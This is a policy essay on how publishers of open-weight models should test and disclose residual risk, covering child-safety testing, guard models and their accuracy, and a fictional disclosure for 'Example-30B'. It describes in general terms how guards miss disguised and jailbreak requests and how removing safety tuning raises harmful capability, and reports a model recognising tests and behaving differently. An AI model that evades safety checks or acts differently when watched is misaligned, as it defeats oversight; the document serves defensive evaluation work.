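Specialist child-safety organisations can provide evidence that a publisher can't lawfully collect. IWF and NCMEC help companies recognise known abuse images, and IWF's analysts can sometimes use hidden data in an image to identify the model that made it. A publisher that has already released open models could ask such an organisation whether offenders use altered versions of them. Finding such use would be direct evidence of misuse, although finding none would be weak evidence of safety.

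Testing a model for unsafe conversation with children usually requires no special legal arrangements. Adult testers can pose as children of different ages, hold long conversations with the model and record whether it notices signs of the user's age, turns the conversation to sex, encourages secrecy or discourages the child from telling an adult. Thinking Machines had Handshake AI test Inkling for child safety. A publisher should repeat the role-played conversations with the kind of companion persona that deployers are likely to add, since a persona can change a model's behaviour even if its weights stay the same.

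### Whom the EU ban binds

When the IWF surveyed the law in March 2026, the EU AI Act did not ban nudification tools, which turn ordinary photos into fake nudes. An amendment has since added them to the Act's banned practices, along with AI systems that generate CSAM, and the ban applies from 2 December 2026. The Act's bans cover placing a system on the EU market, putting it into service and using it, so they can apply to both a company that sells an app and a business that deploys one. The Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover banned practices.

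It is less clear whether the ban applies to publishers that release only weights. The Act distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which also has components such as a user interface. A publisher that runs a public demo or supplies a ready-made image app is offering a system, but one that uploads only weights may not be. It could still have duties as a model provider. The ban is too new for regulators or courts to have settled whether it covers these publishers.

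The Act also puts no duties on individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes, so national criminal law still governs lone offenders. In March, EU lawmakers were still negotiating a directive that would make it a crime to create, fine-tune, possess or distribute models designed to produce CSAM. A publisher that complies with the AI Act's ban should say how, but its compliance isn't evidence of how altered copies of its model behave.

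### Why an age limit isn't a risk estimate

Some publishers bar people under 18 from using a model, as Meta does for Muse Glimmer. This restriction may be sensible, and deployers can take it as a warning not to build a children's product without further work. But children may still use the model, because the publisher of downloadable weights has no accounts to check and a deployer may not ask users their age. The restriction gives no information about how the model behaves with a child.

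The age-limit clause is irrelevant to chemical, biological and cyber harms, because adults can cause all three. A publisher that lists an age limit under child safety should move it to the conditions of use and report separately what happened when testers posed as children.

### What to disclose without a capability score

A publisher can't lawfully score the worst images its model could produce, but it can still give readers enough information to judge the risk.

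| What to report | Details that make it useful |
| --- | --- |
| Data checks | Which datasets the publisher scanned, when, and against whose hash lists; the number of matches; whether it removed them before training and reported them |
| Separation of content | Whether the training data included adult sexual content, images of children or both |
| Modalities | What the model accepts and produces, including photo editing, video and voice, and whether it can call an image generator |
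| Substitute tests | Results for each of the four harms, with the version of the model and the kind of prompts |
| Who tested | The publisher's own staff or a named specialist, and any legal authorisation |
| Harms not tested | Each one by name, with the reason |
| Duties passed to deployers | Filters to add, tests to repeat after fine-tuning, and checks needed before children use the product |

The entry on untested harms needs the most care because "not tested" could mean that the law prevented a test, that the model lacks the necessary modality or that the publisher never tried. For an image model that can depict both children and adult sexual content, the publisher should write that it did not test an altered copy because doing so would be illegal, and that it assumes such a copy could produce CSAM. If the entry is blank, readers may assume that an altered copy could not produce CSAM.

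Duties for deployers should be specific enough to act on. A service that lets users upload or share pictures can match them against hash lists, and a chatbot can use a guard model with a child-safety category. Some deployers will soon have to do more. The UK regulator Ofcom plans to require certain online services to detect previously unknown CSAM as well as known images, with new duties expected from early 2027, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material*. A publisher can help by stating which of these tools it tried with the model and which it only recommends.

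## Counting the effect of guard models and other safety tooling

Publishers often leave part of the protection to deployers. Thinking Machines recommends adding a guard model to Inkling, and OpenAI warns in the gpt-oss model card that some companies will need extra safeguards to match the protections built into its hosted products. A guard model lowers the residual risk only if it recognises the harm and deployers install it. Tests of guard models give very mixed results, and there is hardly any public evidence about how many deployers use one.

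### How a guard model works

A guard model is usually a fairly small language model that runs alongside the main one. A typical check goes like this:

1. The deployer's software takes the user's request, the main model's answer, or both.
2. It puts this text into a template with a list of forbidden categories or a written policy.
3. The guard returns a label such as "safe" or "unsafe", often with the category of harm.
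4. If the deployer wants finer control, the software turns the label into a score. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* uses the probability the guard gives to "unsafe" when it begins its reply.
5. The software compares the score with a threshold, then shows the text, blocks it or sends it to a human reviewer.

An answer that scores 0.6 gets past a guard if the threshold is 0.7, but not if it is 0.5. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text, so a guard's accuracy means little unless the publisher gives the threshold.

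A deployer can use a guard model to check requests, answers or both. Checking requests stops harmful ones before the main model replies. Checking answers lets the main model try to handle a harmful request safely, and blocks the answer only if it is harmful. Meta's *Llama-Guard-4-12B* reports that in some internal tests, checking requests prevented more violations than checking answers but also led to more refusals.

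Most guards need the complete answer, which is a problem for chatbots that display text as they produce it. Alibaba's Qwen team made a streaming version of its guard, Qwen3Guard, that checks each new piece of text and can interrupt the answer. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), this version is slightly less accurate.

Qwen3Guard also has a third label, "controversial", for text that some services would allow and others wouldn't. Its strict mode treats such text as unsafe and its loose mode treats it as safe. The choice of mode can greatly affect its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that were correct. In the Qwen3Guard report, the largest model scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on one set of English prompts, but 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode on another.

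The report's headline average of 90.0 takes the better of the guard's two modes on each of seven benchmarks. Either mode alone would have averaged about 86, just below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a competing guard. A deployer has to choose a mode without knowing what users will send, so the lower figure is more realistic.

### Fixed categories and written policies

Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian come with categories of harm that their makers chose. A deployer that wants to define harm differently may have to train a new classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a guard that takes a written policy from the deployer each time it runs. A policy on biology could allow questions about how vaccines work and forbid help with producing a pathogen. The guard reasons about how the policy applies, then returns a verdict and an explanation.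 The deployer can change the policy without retraining the guard.

Writing a good policy takes some skill. ROOST and OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends including definitions, criteria for what breaks the rules, and examples close to the boundary. Early testing suggested that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best. Putting several policies in one prompt causes a small but meaningful loss of accuracy. A deployer covering weapons, hacking and child safety may therefore do better to run the guard separately for each, though this takes more compute.

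OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which is also slow and expensive to run. For its own products, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out text about biology or self-harm, then has a reasoning model examine that text. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all the computing power. A small company running an open-weight model may not want to pay for that much computing.

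The two kinds of guard overlap. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains how to rewrite Llama Guard's category descriptions, and ShieldGemma takes the text of a policy as part of its input. Granite Guardian also accepts custom criteria, but IBM says deployers need to test them. A guard trained on one set of categories may not follow another set well.

### Coverage of the four harm domains

None of the fixed-category guards separates chemical from biological weapons, and some name neither.

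| Guard | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Child safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 4 | One category, shared with radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive weapons | Hacking, under non-violent crimes; a separate category for abuse of tools that run code | A category for child sexual exploitation |
| Qwen3Guard | Weapons in general, under violence | Hacking, under non-violent illegal acts | Not named; sexual content in general |
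| ShieldGemma | Not named; "dangerous content" | Not named; "dangerous content" | Not named; sexually explicit content |
| Granite Guardian | Not named; general harm and violence | Not named; general harm and unethical behaviour | Not named; sexual content |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Whatever the deployer's policy covers | Whatever the deployer's policy covers | Whatever the policy covers; OpenAI supplies policies for teenagers |

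A guard model may catch harms that its categories don't name. ShieldGemma, for example, would probably flag an obvious request for a nerve agent as dangerous content. But a publisher can't claim that it covers chemical weapons without testing it. Newer versions of a guard model don't necessarily add the missing categories. Ollama, a service for running models locally, lists much the same harm categories for Granite Guardian 4.1.

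A guard model's list of harm categories doesn't show how accurately it detects each one. Meta averages its published results for Llama Guard 4 over 13 categories, so readers can't tell how well the model detects weapons requests or child exploitation. The average also leaves out the category for abuse of code tools.

Guard models also leave gaps in child safety. OpenAI's ready-made policies cover romantic role-play, sexual content and dangerous challenges, which suits a chatbot that teenagers use, but gpt-oss-safeguard accepts only text. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* describes an image version that covers dangerous, sexually explicit and violent pictures. Google removed CSAM from the training data, as it had to, and the guard could not learn from examples of it, so a publisher shouldn't present a general image guard as a CSAM detector.

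### How accurate guards are

Even in Meta's own tests, its guard model Llama Guard 4 made many errors. It caught 69% of harmful answers in English and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones. In seven other languages, it caught 43% and wrongly flagged 3%. With prompts that contained a single image, it caught 41%.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) independently compared ten guards on 1,445 English prompts. Most came from public collections, but 145 were new. The table shows five of the guards.

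| Guard | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts allowed | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.0% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 77.1% | 88.0% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 57.6% | 64.1% | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 32.2% | 95.9% | 57.5% | 29.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 21.8% | 97.3% | 51.1% | 24.8% |

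Young suggests that the guards may have been trained on the public prompts or fitted too closely to their style. The last two columns exaggerate the drop because accuracy includes harmless prompts, which most guards handle well. Harmless prompts made up 38% of the public set but only 7% of the new one. Judging by the study's counts, Qwen3Guard still went from catching about 90% of harmful prompts to about a third. Llama Guard 3 8B hardly got worse, catching roughly a fifth to a quarter in both sets.

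Llama Guard probably also scored low because it has no category for jailbreaks, and about three quarters of the harmful prompts were jailbreaks collected from the internet. Qwen3Guard has such a category, but Llama Guard doesn't because Meta offers a separate model, Prompt Guard, to detect them. A deployer that installed only Llama Guard would still have this gap.

The new prompts mostly disguised harmful aims as business or research. The guards did worst on requests that used the language of corporate security testing, and even the best guard caught only 25% of these. It is debatable whether some of these prompts are harmful. One of Young's examples asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and a trainee might ask that for good reasons. A single message doesn't always reveal the sender's intention, and a guard that blocked every such question would be useless to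 defenders.

Young also found that two guards sometimes answered harmful prompts instead of classifying them. Nemotron Safety 8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%. A deployer can limit the damage by never showing a guard's output to users and blocking any request for which the guard doesn't return a valid label.

### Other languages, disguised requests and agents

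Guards can lose much of their accuracy outside English. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports that WildGuard had an F1 score of 93.9 on English prompts and 17.3 on Arabic ones. ShieldGemma 9B fell from 75.8 to 50.9, while a mid-sized Qwen3Guard in strict mode fell only from 92.1 to 88.4. IBM trained and tested Granite Guardian only on English.

Many multilingual tests use machine translation, which can lose local expressions. For *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead generated requests and answers directly in 13 language settings, based on rules from each place's AI regulations and guidance. The table shows the share of harmful items that three guards caught.

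| Guard | Direct requests | Disguised requests | Requests with an added attack | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 94% | 72% | 43% | 44% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 30% | 16% | 19% | 3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 44% | 4% | 3% | 3% |

This comparison favours gpt-oss-safeguard, which received the relevant rule with every item. The other two relied on their built-in categories, which were not designed to cover every regulation. The gap was much smaller on six older multilingual benchmarks, with average F1 scores of 0.71 for gpt-oss-safeguard, 0.69 for Qwen3Guard and 0.55 for Llama Guard 4. Reading a policy seems to help most when the policy differs from the usual categories. It also had a drawback, since gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly flagged 27% of the harmless requests that closely resembled direct harmful ones.

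Zhao and colleagues used the same data to develop a competing guard, and human annotators agreed with their labels only 81.6% of the time. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general finding that disguising a request or adding an attack makes it much harder to catch.

Requests to agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, are also hard to classify. An instruction can look like ordinary office work and still cause harm when an agent carries it out. *SafePro* (2026) tested guard models on unsafe instructions for professional work. With a policy written for the test, gpt-oss-safeguard 20B detected 50.5% of them, while Qwen3Guard 8B detected 10.9%.

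### How many harmful answers get through

A guard's catch rate is only one part of its effect on risk. The number of harmful answers that reach users also depends on how often the main model refuses and how many deployments have a guard:

harmful answers = harmful requests × share the model answers × (1 − share of requests checked × share the guard catches)

In a hypothetical example, people send 1,000 harmful requests and the model answers 100 of them. A guard that catches 80% of those answers lets 20 through. If only 70% of the requests go to deployments that use the guard, 14 harmful answers get past it and deployments without it produce another 30, for a total of 44.

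| Set-up | Harmful answers that reach users |
| --- | --- |
| Model with its refusals, no guard | 100 |
| Guard that catches 80% | 20 |
| Guard that shares the model's blind spots and catches 40% | 60 |
| Better guard on 70% of requests, none on the other 30% | 44 |
| Refusals removed, no guard | Up to 1,000 |

The 40% in the third row illustrates a common mistake, which is to multiply the main model's failure rate by the guard's failure rate on a benchmark. This assumes that the two fail independently. Suppose a guard catches 80% of harmful requests on a benchmark. Most of those may be obvious requests that the main model would have refused anyway. The guard adds protection only on harmful requests the model fails to refuse, which tend to be disguised or unusual, and its catch rate on those could be much lower.

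There are reasons to expect a guard model to share the failures of a model from the same family. Meta made Llama Guard 4 from Llama 4 Scout and says that its training data may limit its judgment. OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard from gpt-oss, and the Qwen team built Qwen3Guard on Qwen3 and used other Qwen models to label its training data. In *BabelSafe*, the harmful answers came from a Qwen3 model, and Qwen3Guard caught only 3% of them. Llama Guard 4, which comes from a different family, also caught only 3%, so this result may only show that the answers were hard to recognise. A publisher can measure the overlap by running the guard on the harmful requests that its own model answered.

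Fine-tuning can also increase the number of harmful answers that get past a guard model. If fine-tuning on harmless data raises the number of harmful requests the model answers from 100 to 300, a guard that catches 80% of those answers will miss 60 instead of 20.

People can also retry requests that fail. In the second row of the table, 2% of harmful requests succeed. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, someone who made 50 attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better. A guard that judges each message separately can't respond to repeated attempts, but a deployer can limit or ban accounts that keep triggering it.

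### The cost of false alarms

Most requests to an ordinary service are harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate affects many people. A guard model with a 1% false-alarm rate would block 10,000 out of a million harmless requests. If the service also received 1,000 harmful requests and the guard model caught them all, ten of every eleven blocked requests would still be harmless.

Many real guards wrongly flag more than 1% of harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 8.8% of the harmless prompts in Young's study, nearly all of which came from ordinary conversations. At that rate, a million harmless requests would produce 88,000 false alarms. Llama Guard 3 1B flagged more than a third of the harmless prompts, which helps explain why it caught more harmful ones than the larger version did.

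False alarms are worst for people whose legitimate requests resemble misuse. A badly chosen guard could delay a hospital's security team during a network intrusion, just as hosted models' safeguards delayed Hugging Face's team. It could also stop a child from describing abuse to a support service. If a guard blocks too many legitimate requests, deployers will raise its threshold or switch it off, which weakens the protection against misuse.

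### Who is protected

A guard model protects people when someone other than the attacker controls the software. It can stop a medical chatbot from accidentally giving dangerous advice, and it can deter people who would give up after trying a harmful request on a public website. It also protects other users of a responsibly run service, including children.

A guard model does nothing against a determined person who runs the weights privately, because that person can leave the guard out. Tse and colleagues and Casper and colleagues both call this trivial. When assessing biological weapons risk, the publisher should therefore assume the guard is absent in estimating what such a person could do. For a company choosing a customer service model, however, the same guard might be one of the most important parts of the disclosure.

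Tse and colleagues point out that guards still help prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated people and give deployers a starting point for their own safety systems. Many deployers couldn't build a guard themselves. A guard also makes up for some of the protection that a model loses during harmless fine-tuning, because training the main model doesn't change the guard's weights. The publisher can also release a better guard later, although deployers have to install it.

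Publishing a guard model helps attackers a little, since they can download it and practise against it before trying a real service. Deployers can reduce this advantage by adding their own private rules and watching for repeated attempts. Overconfidence is probably the larger danger. If a publisher advertises a guard prominently and reports only results with it switched on, readers may think the downloadable model is much safer than it is.

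### Other safety tools

Simple output filters look for fixed patterns, such as known malicious code or a password in an answer. They take little compute and behave predictably, but they miss anything that doesn't match a pattern. Hash matching similarly misses images that don't match known ones. A system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions, takes almost no effort to add but works only if the model follows it.

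For agents, permissions may matter more than guard models. A deployer can limit which files, accounts and websites an agent can use and require human approval before it deletes data or spends money. These limits hold even if no guard model detects a harmful instruction. Granite Guardian can check an agent's tool calls, but IBM designed this check to find errors such as an invented parameter, so a correctly written command to delete the wrong database could pass.

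Anyone who runs an agent privately can set its permissions, so limits on permissions mostly reduce accidents and hijacking. A publisher that reports an agent's safety results should describe the permissions used in the test, because a deployer that grants wider access will face more risk.

### What hosting platforms can control

Two kinds of company host open-weight models. Download sites such as Hugging Face and ModelScope distribute the files, and can remove altered versions, display warnings and ask people to identify themselves. Companies that run models for customers can also monitor requests, install guards and close accounts.

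Tse and colleagues regard platforms and deployers as the main remaining points of control once weights are public, and suggest that they check customers' identities and monitor use. Platforms and deployers have limited influence, partly because people often upload altered models without the original's restrictions on use.

Access checks can also slow the spread of safety tools. To download Llama Guard 4 from Meta's page on Hugging Face, people must give their full legal name, date of birth and organisation, and accept a licence. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard under a standard licence that lets anyone use and modify it. A publisher that wants deployers to add a guard should make it at least as easy to get as the main model.

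### How many deployers use a guard

Of the numbers in the invented example, publishers know least about the 70%. A June 2026 copy of Llama Guard 4's Hugging Face page shows 154,991 downloads in a month, about a twentieth of the monthly downloads that Casper and colleagues reported for gpt-oss-120b.

The share of deployments with a guard could be higher or lower than one in twenty, because the figures come from different months, users of gpt-oss can choose gpt-oss-safeguard or another guard, and one download can serve millions of people or none. But these figures don't support assuming that most deployments have a guard. OpenAI names four organisations, including Discord, that helped test gpt-oss-safeguard before its release, which is evidence of interest rather than regular use.

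Publishers could survey large deployers and ask hosting companies what share of requests to a model passes through a guard. Until they have this evidence, they should show how the result changes under different assumptions about that share. In the invented example, 20 harmful answers get through if every deployment uses the better guard, 60 if half of the requests pass through it, and 100 if none do.

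### What to say about the tooling

A publisher should give the following information about any guard or other tool that it counts as a safeguard:

- **Results with and without it.** Report both for each harm domain, on the same requests, along with the false-alarm rate on ordinary harmless ones.
- **The exact set-up.** Name the guard's version and size, the threshold or mode, the policy or prompt template, and whether it checked requests, answers or both. In Young's study, changing only the template moved ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy from 48.6% to 69.3%.
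- **What it doesn't cover.** List the domains, languages and types of input that the guard wasn't built for or that nobody tested.
- **Who must install it.** Say whether the guard comes with the weights and runs by default. OpenAI doesn't serve gpt-oss-safeguard through its own products, for example, so deployers have to run it on their own infrastructure.
- **Evidence of adoption.** Give the source and date of any figures, and don't treat downloads as deployments. If there is no evidence, say so.

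A publisher may want to withhold the prompts that got past the guard and the details of a deployer's private rules. It can still publish the number of failures in each domain. It should also send the failures to the guard's maker, who can use them to improve the next version.

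## Writing the disclosure: a worked example

After testing its model in each domain, a publisher has to report the results in a form readers can use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, but the safety sections often gave only general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without explaining what the publisher had tested or when the safeguards failed.

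Chae and colleagues found words linked to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in 256 cards. That count probably overstates how many cards discussed those risks, because the search terms included "capability". Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how often safety-related words appeared, so a popular model isn't necessarily well documented.

### A template

Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card for open-weight models, with fields for known failures, untested areas and a safety contact. It makes benchmark scores optional and puts more weight on a model's origins, including any other models whose answers the publisher used as training data. Origins matter because a model can inherit another's habits of refusal. But they don't show what an altered copy could do, so a disclosure of residual risk needs the scores as well. It should have seven parts:

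1. The exact version of the weights, the dates of the tests, and the models it was built from or trained to imitate
2. A summary table with one row for each harm domain
3. A short statement of what each row supports
4. Details of each test
5. Known failures, and harms the publisher did not test, with reasons
6. Safeguards for deployers to add, and tests to repeat after fine-tuning
7. A safety contact, a list of changes and the date of the next review

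For the test details, a publisher can use the checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which was developed with advice from 23 experts. Its 28 criteria include the number and format of the questions, the safeguards switched on during the test, the number of runs and the margin of error. The information has to be in the report itself, so a link to another paper doesn't count. McCaslin and colleagues wrote the checklist for chemical and biological benchmarks but say much of it also suits cyber tests. The checklist covers only the quality of the reporting, so a badly designed test could still meet every criterion.

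### The summary table

This example describes Example-30B, a text-only model with 30 billion parameters published by Example Labs. The model, the publisher, the scores and all other details are fictional.

| Domain | As released | With guard model | Safety tuning removed | Best existing open model | Strength of evidence | Judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 38% | Not measured | 52% | 50% | Moderate | Near the baseline |
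| Chemistry | 70% | Not measured | 76% | 80% | Weak: knowledge test only | Below the baseline in knowledge; practical help unknown |
| Cyber | 12% | Not measured | 31% | 24% | Moderate | Above the baseline; release in stages |
| Child safety | No capability score; refused 99% of lawful text prompts | Not measured | Not tested | No comparison | Weak: refusals only | Treat as unprotected after alteration |

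The biology score comes from 200 questions about laboratory problems, and the chemistry score from 400 multiple-choice questions. For cyber, the model made ten attempts at each of 40 tasks that involved exploiting a software flaw. The child-safety test used 300 prompts.

Example Labs uses "strong" only for realistic tests that include specialist training and that an outside group has checked. "Moderate" means practical tests on a copy of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and "weak" means tests of knowledge or refusals alone. Publishers should define these words because companies could otherwise give different labels to the same kind of test.

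In the full document, the fifth column lists the best existing open model in each domain and the date of the comparison. Example Labs removed the refusals from those models too and gave them the same tools as its own. OpenAI's comparison was less even on one of its biology tests for gpt-oss, because gpt-oss could browse the web but three competing open models could not.

Example Labs recommends a guard model but hasn't tested one with Example-30B, so every entry in the column is "not measured". The lab should keep the column so that deployers can see what hasn't been tested. It shouldn't fill the column with the guard maker's own benchmark results, since the guard may do worse on the harmful requests that Example-30B answers.

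### The statement each row supports

In biology, removing the safety tuning raised the score by 14 percentage points, to about the level of the best existing open model. Example Labs could write:

> With its refusals removed, Example-30B answered 104 of 200 laboratory troubleshooting questions correctly. The best existing open model answered 100. The test is too small to show which model is better, and Example Labs did not try training Example-30B further in biology.

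This statement doesn't call the model safe, because the existing model might itself be dangerous.

The chemistry score is higher than the biology score, but the two tests differ, so this doesn't mean that the model is more dangerous in chemistry. The comparison with the baseline is more useful:

> With its refusals removed, Example-30B scored 76% on a multiple-choice chemistry test, compared with 80% for the best existing open model. Example Labs has not tested whether the model can help with practical chemistry, so it gives no overall rating for chemical weapons risk.

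For cyber and child safety, the table sets a vague sentence beside a precise statement.

| Domain | Vague | Precise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber | "Example-30B may assist with some cybersecurity tasks, and Example Labs is releasing it responsibly." | "With its refusals removed, Example-30B succeeded in 31% of attempts to exploit software flaws, compared with 24% for the best existing open model. Example Labs will therefore give network defenders early access before it publishes the weights." |
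| Child safety | "Example-30B has strong protections against child sexual exploitation." | "The released model refused 297 of 300 lawful text prompts. On legal advice, Example Labs did not test an altered copy. Deployers and hosting platforms should assume that such a copy has no protection." |

The vague cyber sentence would be true of almost any language model, so a network defender can't act on it. The vague child-safety sentence is worse because readers may think it covers altered copies, which Example Labs never tested.

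The 99% refusal rate also depends on how hard the prompts were. On requests for sexual content involving minors, OpenAI's smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, avoided unsafe answers 97.1% of the time in a standard test. That fell to 86.6% in a harder test with longer, more realistic conversations. Example Labs should therefore say whether its prompts were direct requests, disguised requests or whole conversations.

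A sentence can also be vague because it combines different claims. Thinking Machines reported that outside testers of its Inkling models found no capabilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk or, "where relevant", did not find the safeguards meaningfully weaker than those of existing open models. Readers can't tell which finding applies to child safety and which to weapons. Reporting the findings separately for each domain would avoid this.

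### How to state uncertainty

A margin of error shows how much a difference between two scores could be due to chance. If both models answer n questions and score p₁ and p₂, the approximate 95% margin for the difference is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

For biology, Example-30B scores 0.52 and the best existing open model scores 0.50. With n = 200, the margin is about 10 percentage points, so Example-30B could be anywhere from 8 points worse to 12 points better. The formula treats the two scores as independent. Comparing the models question by question usually gives a narrower range, because they tend to get the same questions wrong.

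The cyber result is less clear, because the 7-point lead could be due to chance. If all 400 attempts were independent, the margin would be about 6 points, just small enough to rule out chance. But a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again, so ten attempts at one task provide less information than single attempts at ten tasks. If all ten attempts at a task always had the same result, the margin would be nearly 20 points. The real margin is probably in between.

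Example Labs should still treat the lead as real. A staged release would take a few extra weeks, but Example Labs could never take back weights it published by mistake. It should also have set a rule before seeing the scores, for example that a lead of more than 5 points requires a staged release. McCaslin and colleagues ask publishers to say which scores would show or rule out a dangerous capability, and whether they chose those scores before the test. Under this example rule, only the cyber lead requires a staged release. But the biology range extends to 12 points, so Example Labs should add more questions before release or admit that it can't rule out a larger lead.

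The margin of error doesn't account for every source of uncertainty. In chemistry it is only about 6 points, but the evidence is weak because the test covers only knowledge. The disclosure should describe these other uncertainties in words, including whether each could make the estimate too low or too high. Specialist training or better software could raise Example-30B's scores, while a test that gives the model hints may make it look more capable than it is.

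Meta used the phrase "unable to rule out" when it rated Muse Spark high-risk, which makes clear that a rating reflects doubt as well as demonstrated ability. Apollo Research had found that Muse Spark recognised that it was being tested more often than any other model it had examined. Meta then reported evidence that this affected the model's behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities. Numbers like these are more useful than a general warning that tests have limits.

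The publisher should disclose any disagreement with reviewers. An appendix to the gpt-oss model card lists advice OpenAI rejected, with the company's reasons.

### What to withhold

The test for any detail is whether it would save an attacker work that downloading the model doesn't already save. Example Labs should keep the following out of the public document:

- hazardous test questions and the model's answers to them
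- the altered weights, and the data and settings used to make them
- prompts that got past the model's refusals or a guard model
- software flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and working exploits for them.

Hiding how Example Labs removed the refusals gives limited protection, because methods for removing them are already public. Hiding specialist training data matters more, since an attacker may find it hard to collect. Chae and colleagues' template has a field for the most effective way to bypass the model's safeguards. In that field, Example Labs should publish only the general type of method and roughly how much time and money it took, because defenders need to know how easy the change is but don't need instructions for making it.

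Deciding whether to publish the scores themselves is harder. Criminals could learn from the cyber score that Example-30B may be the best open model for exploiting software. But they could also find this out by trying the model, while many defenders wouldn't have time to test every new release. Example Labs should publish the score and give defenders a head start.

A publisher could also use safety as an excuse to hide embarrassing results. To prevent this, McCaslin and colleagues propose that the publisher give the sensitive details to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that party's statement about them. They also suggest printing a test question with the dangerous parts blacked out. Their sample hides the pathogen's name and the steps of the procedure, but readers can still see the kind of answer required, its length and the question's difficulty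 ranking.

For Example-30B, the outside statement could read: "The institute read all 200 biology questions and a random sample of 50 answers. It agrees with the published description of the test and found no errors that would change the score." This is much more informative than a note that experts reviewed the work.

### Three versions of the document

Some readers need details that would be dangerous in public. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several AI developers already share many details of their tests with outside organisations such as national AI safety institutes. Example Labs could divide its document like this:

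| Content | Public version | Version for vetted parties | Regulator's version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scores, margins of error and judgements | All | The same | The same |
| Test questions | One redacted example for each capability test | Samples relevant to the reader's work | All |
| Removal of safety tuning | Type of method, cost and time | Enough detail to repeat the test | Full method and records |
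| Unfixed software flaws | Number found and number fixed | Details of each flaw, only for the people who maintain that software | Number, progress and any details the law requires |
| Release decision | The rule set in advance and the main reasons | The same | Internal disagreements and all the evidence considered |

Vetted parties could include hosting platforms, security teams and academic evaluators. Each should get only what it needs, so a hospital's security team would see more about the cyber tests than the public version contains, but no more about biology. The public version should explain who can apply for access and how Example Labs decides, because otherwise Example Labs could exclude its critics. Any version may leak, so Example Labs should show the most hazardous material to a few people in person instead of sending copies. No version should contain material that is illegal to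 possess.

All three versions must contain the same scores and judgements. The public version can rightly leave out hazardous detail, but it would be misleading if it listed the cyber risk as moderate when the regulator's version listed it as high. Giving all three the same version number makes it easier to keep them consistent. The regulator's version can also be the basis for any legally required report.

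### Duties after release

Example Labs can't watch people use the downloaded model, so it depends partly on others to report problems. In the disclosure, the company should give an address that staff check regularly, a time within which they will reply, and a secure way to send hazardous findings. It should tell people not to send it suspected child sexual abuse material, and direct them to the police or an authorised hotline instead. It should also promise not to take legal action against researchers who test the model in good faith and report problems privately first.

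The company can also look for problems itself. Tse and colleagues suggest checking altered versions on public sites, sharing warnings with other organisations, and watching for misuse of similar hosted models. For example, if people try to use a hosted model for a new kind of fraud, others may be doing the same with open ones.

When Example Labs confirms a serious incident, it should publish a notice with the date, the affected versions, the type of harm and what deployers should do. It can leave out details that would help someone repeat the incident. The law may also set a deadline for telling a regulator, but deployers shouldn't have to wait for that process to finish.

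A correction is needed when the disclosure turns out to be wrong or out of date, even if nobody has been harmed. Suppose a researcher gets much better cyber results from Example-30B two months after release by using new agent software. Example Labs repeats the test on both models and publishes this:

> Version 1.1, 3 March. New agent software raises Example-30B's cyber score, measured without refusals, from 31% to 45%. The best existing open model in the original comparison now scores 33%. Deployers should restrict the model's access to their networks and repeat their own security tests.

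Testing both models again matters because the same software could have improved them equally. Here the lead grew from 7 points to 12. Example Labs should keep the old score beside the new one so that anyone who relied on version 1.0 can see what changed.

### When to test again

Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts of a model after any material change to its training data, post-training, architecture, tools or release mode. Post-training means any training after pretraining, including safety tuning. The table applies their list to later versions of Example-30B.

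| What changes | Example | What to test again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Example Labs adds a large collection of scientific papers | Biology and chemistry, with refusals removed |
| Post-training | The model practises programming tasks | Cyber first, then refusals in every domain |
| Architecture | The model can now read images | Every domain, including child-safety tests with lawful images |
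| Tools | The model gains web search and a terminal | Cyber tasks, and biology and chemistry with documents the model can find |
| Release mode | A hosted version becomes a public download, or a smaller version runs on a laptop | Altered copies, and the comparison with open models that run on the same hardware |

A change in one domain can affect another, so a publisher should also run a short set of tests across all domains. New post-training can have a large effect, as the jump in cyber ability from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 showed. Estimates go out of date even when the model stays the same, so Example Labs should put a review date in the document, no more than three months away for cyber.

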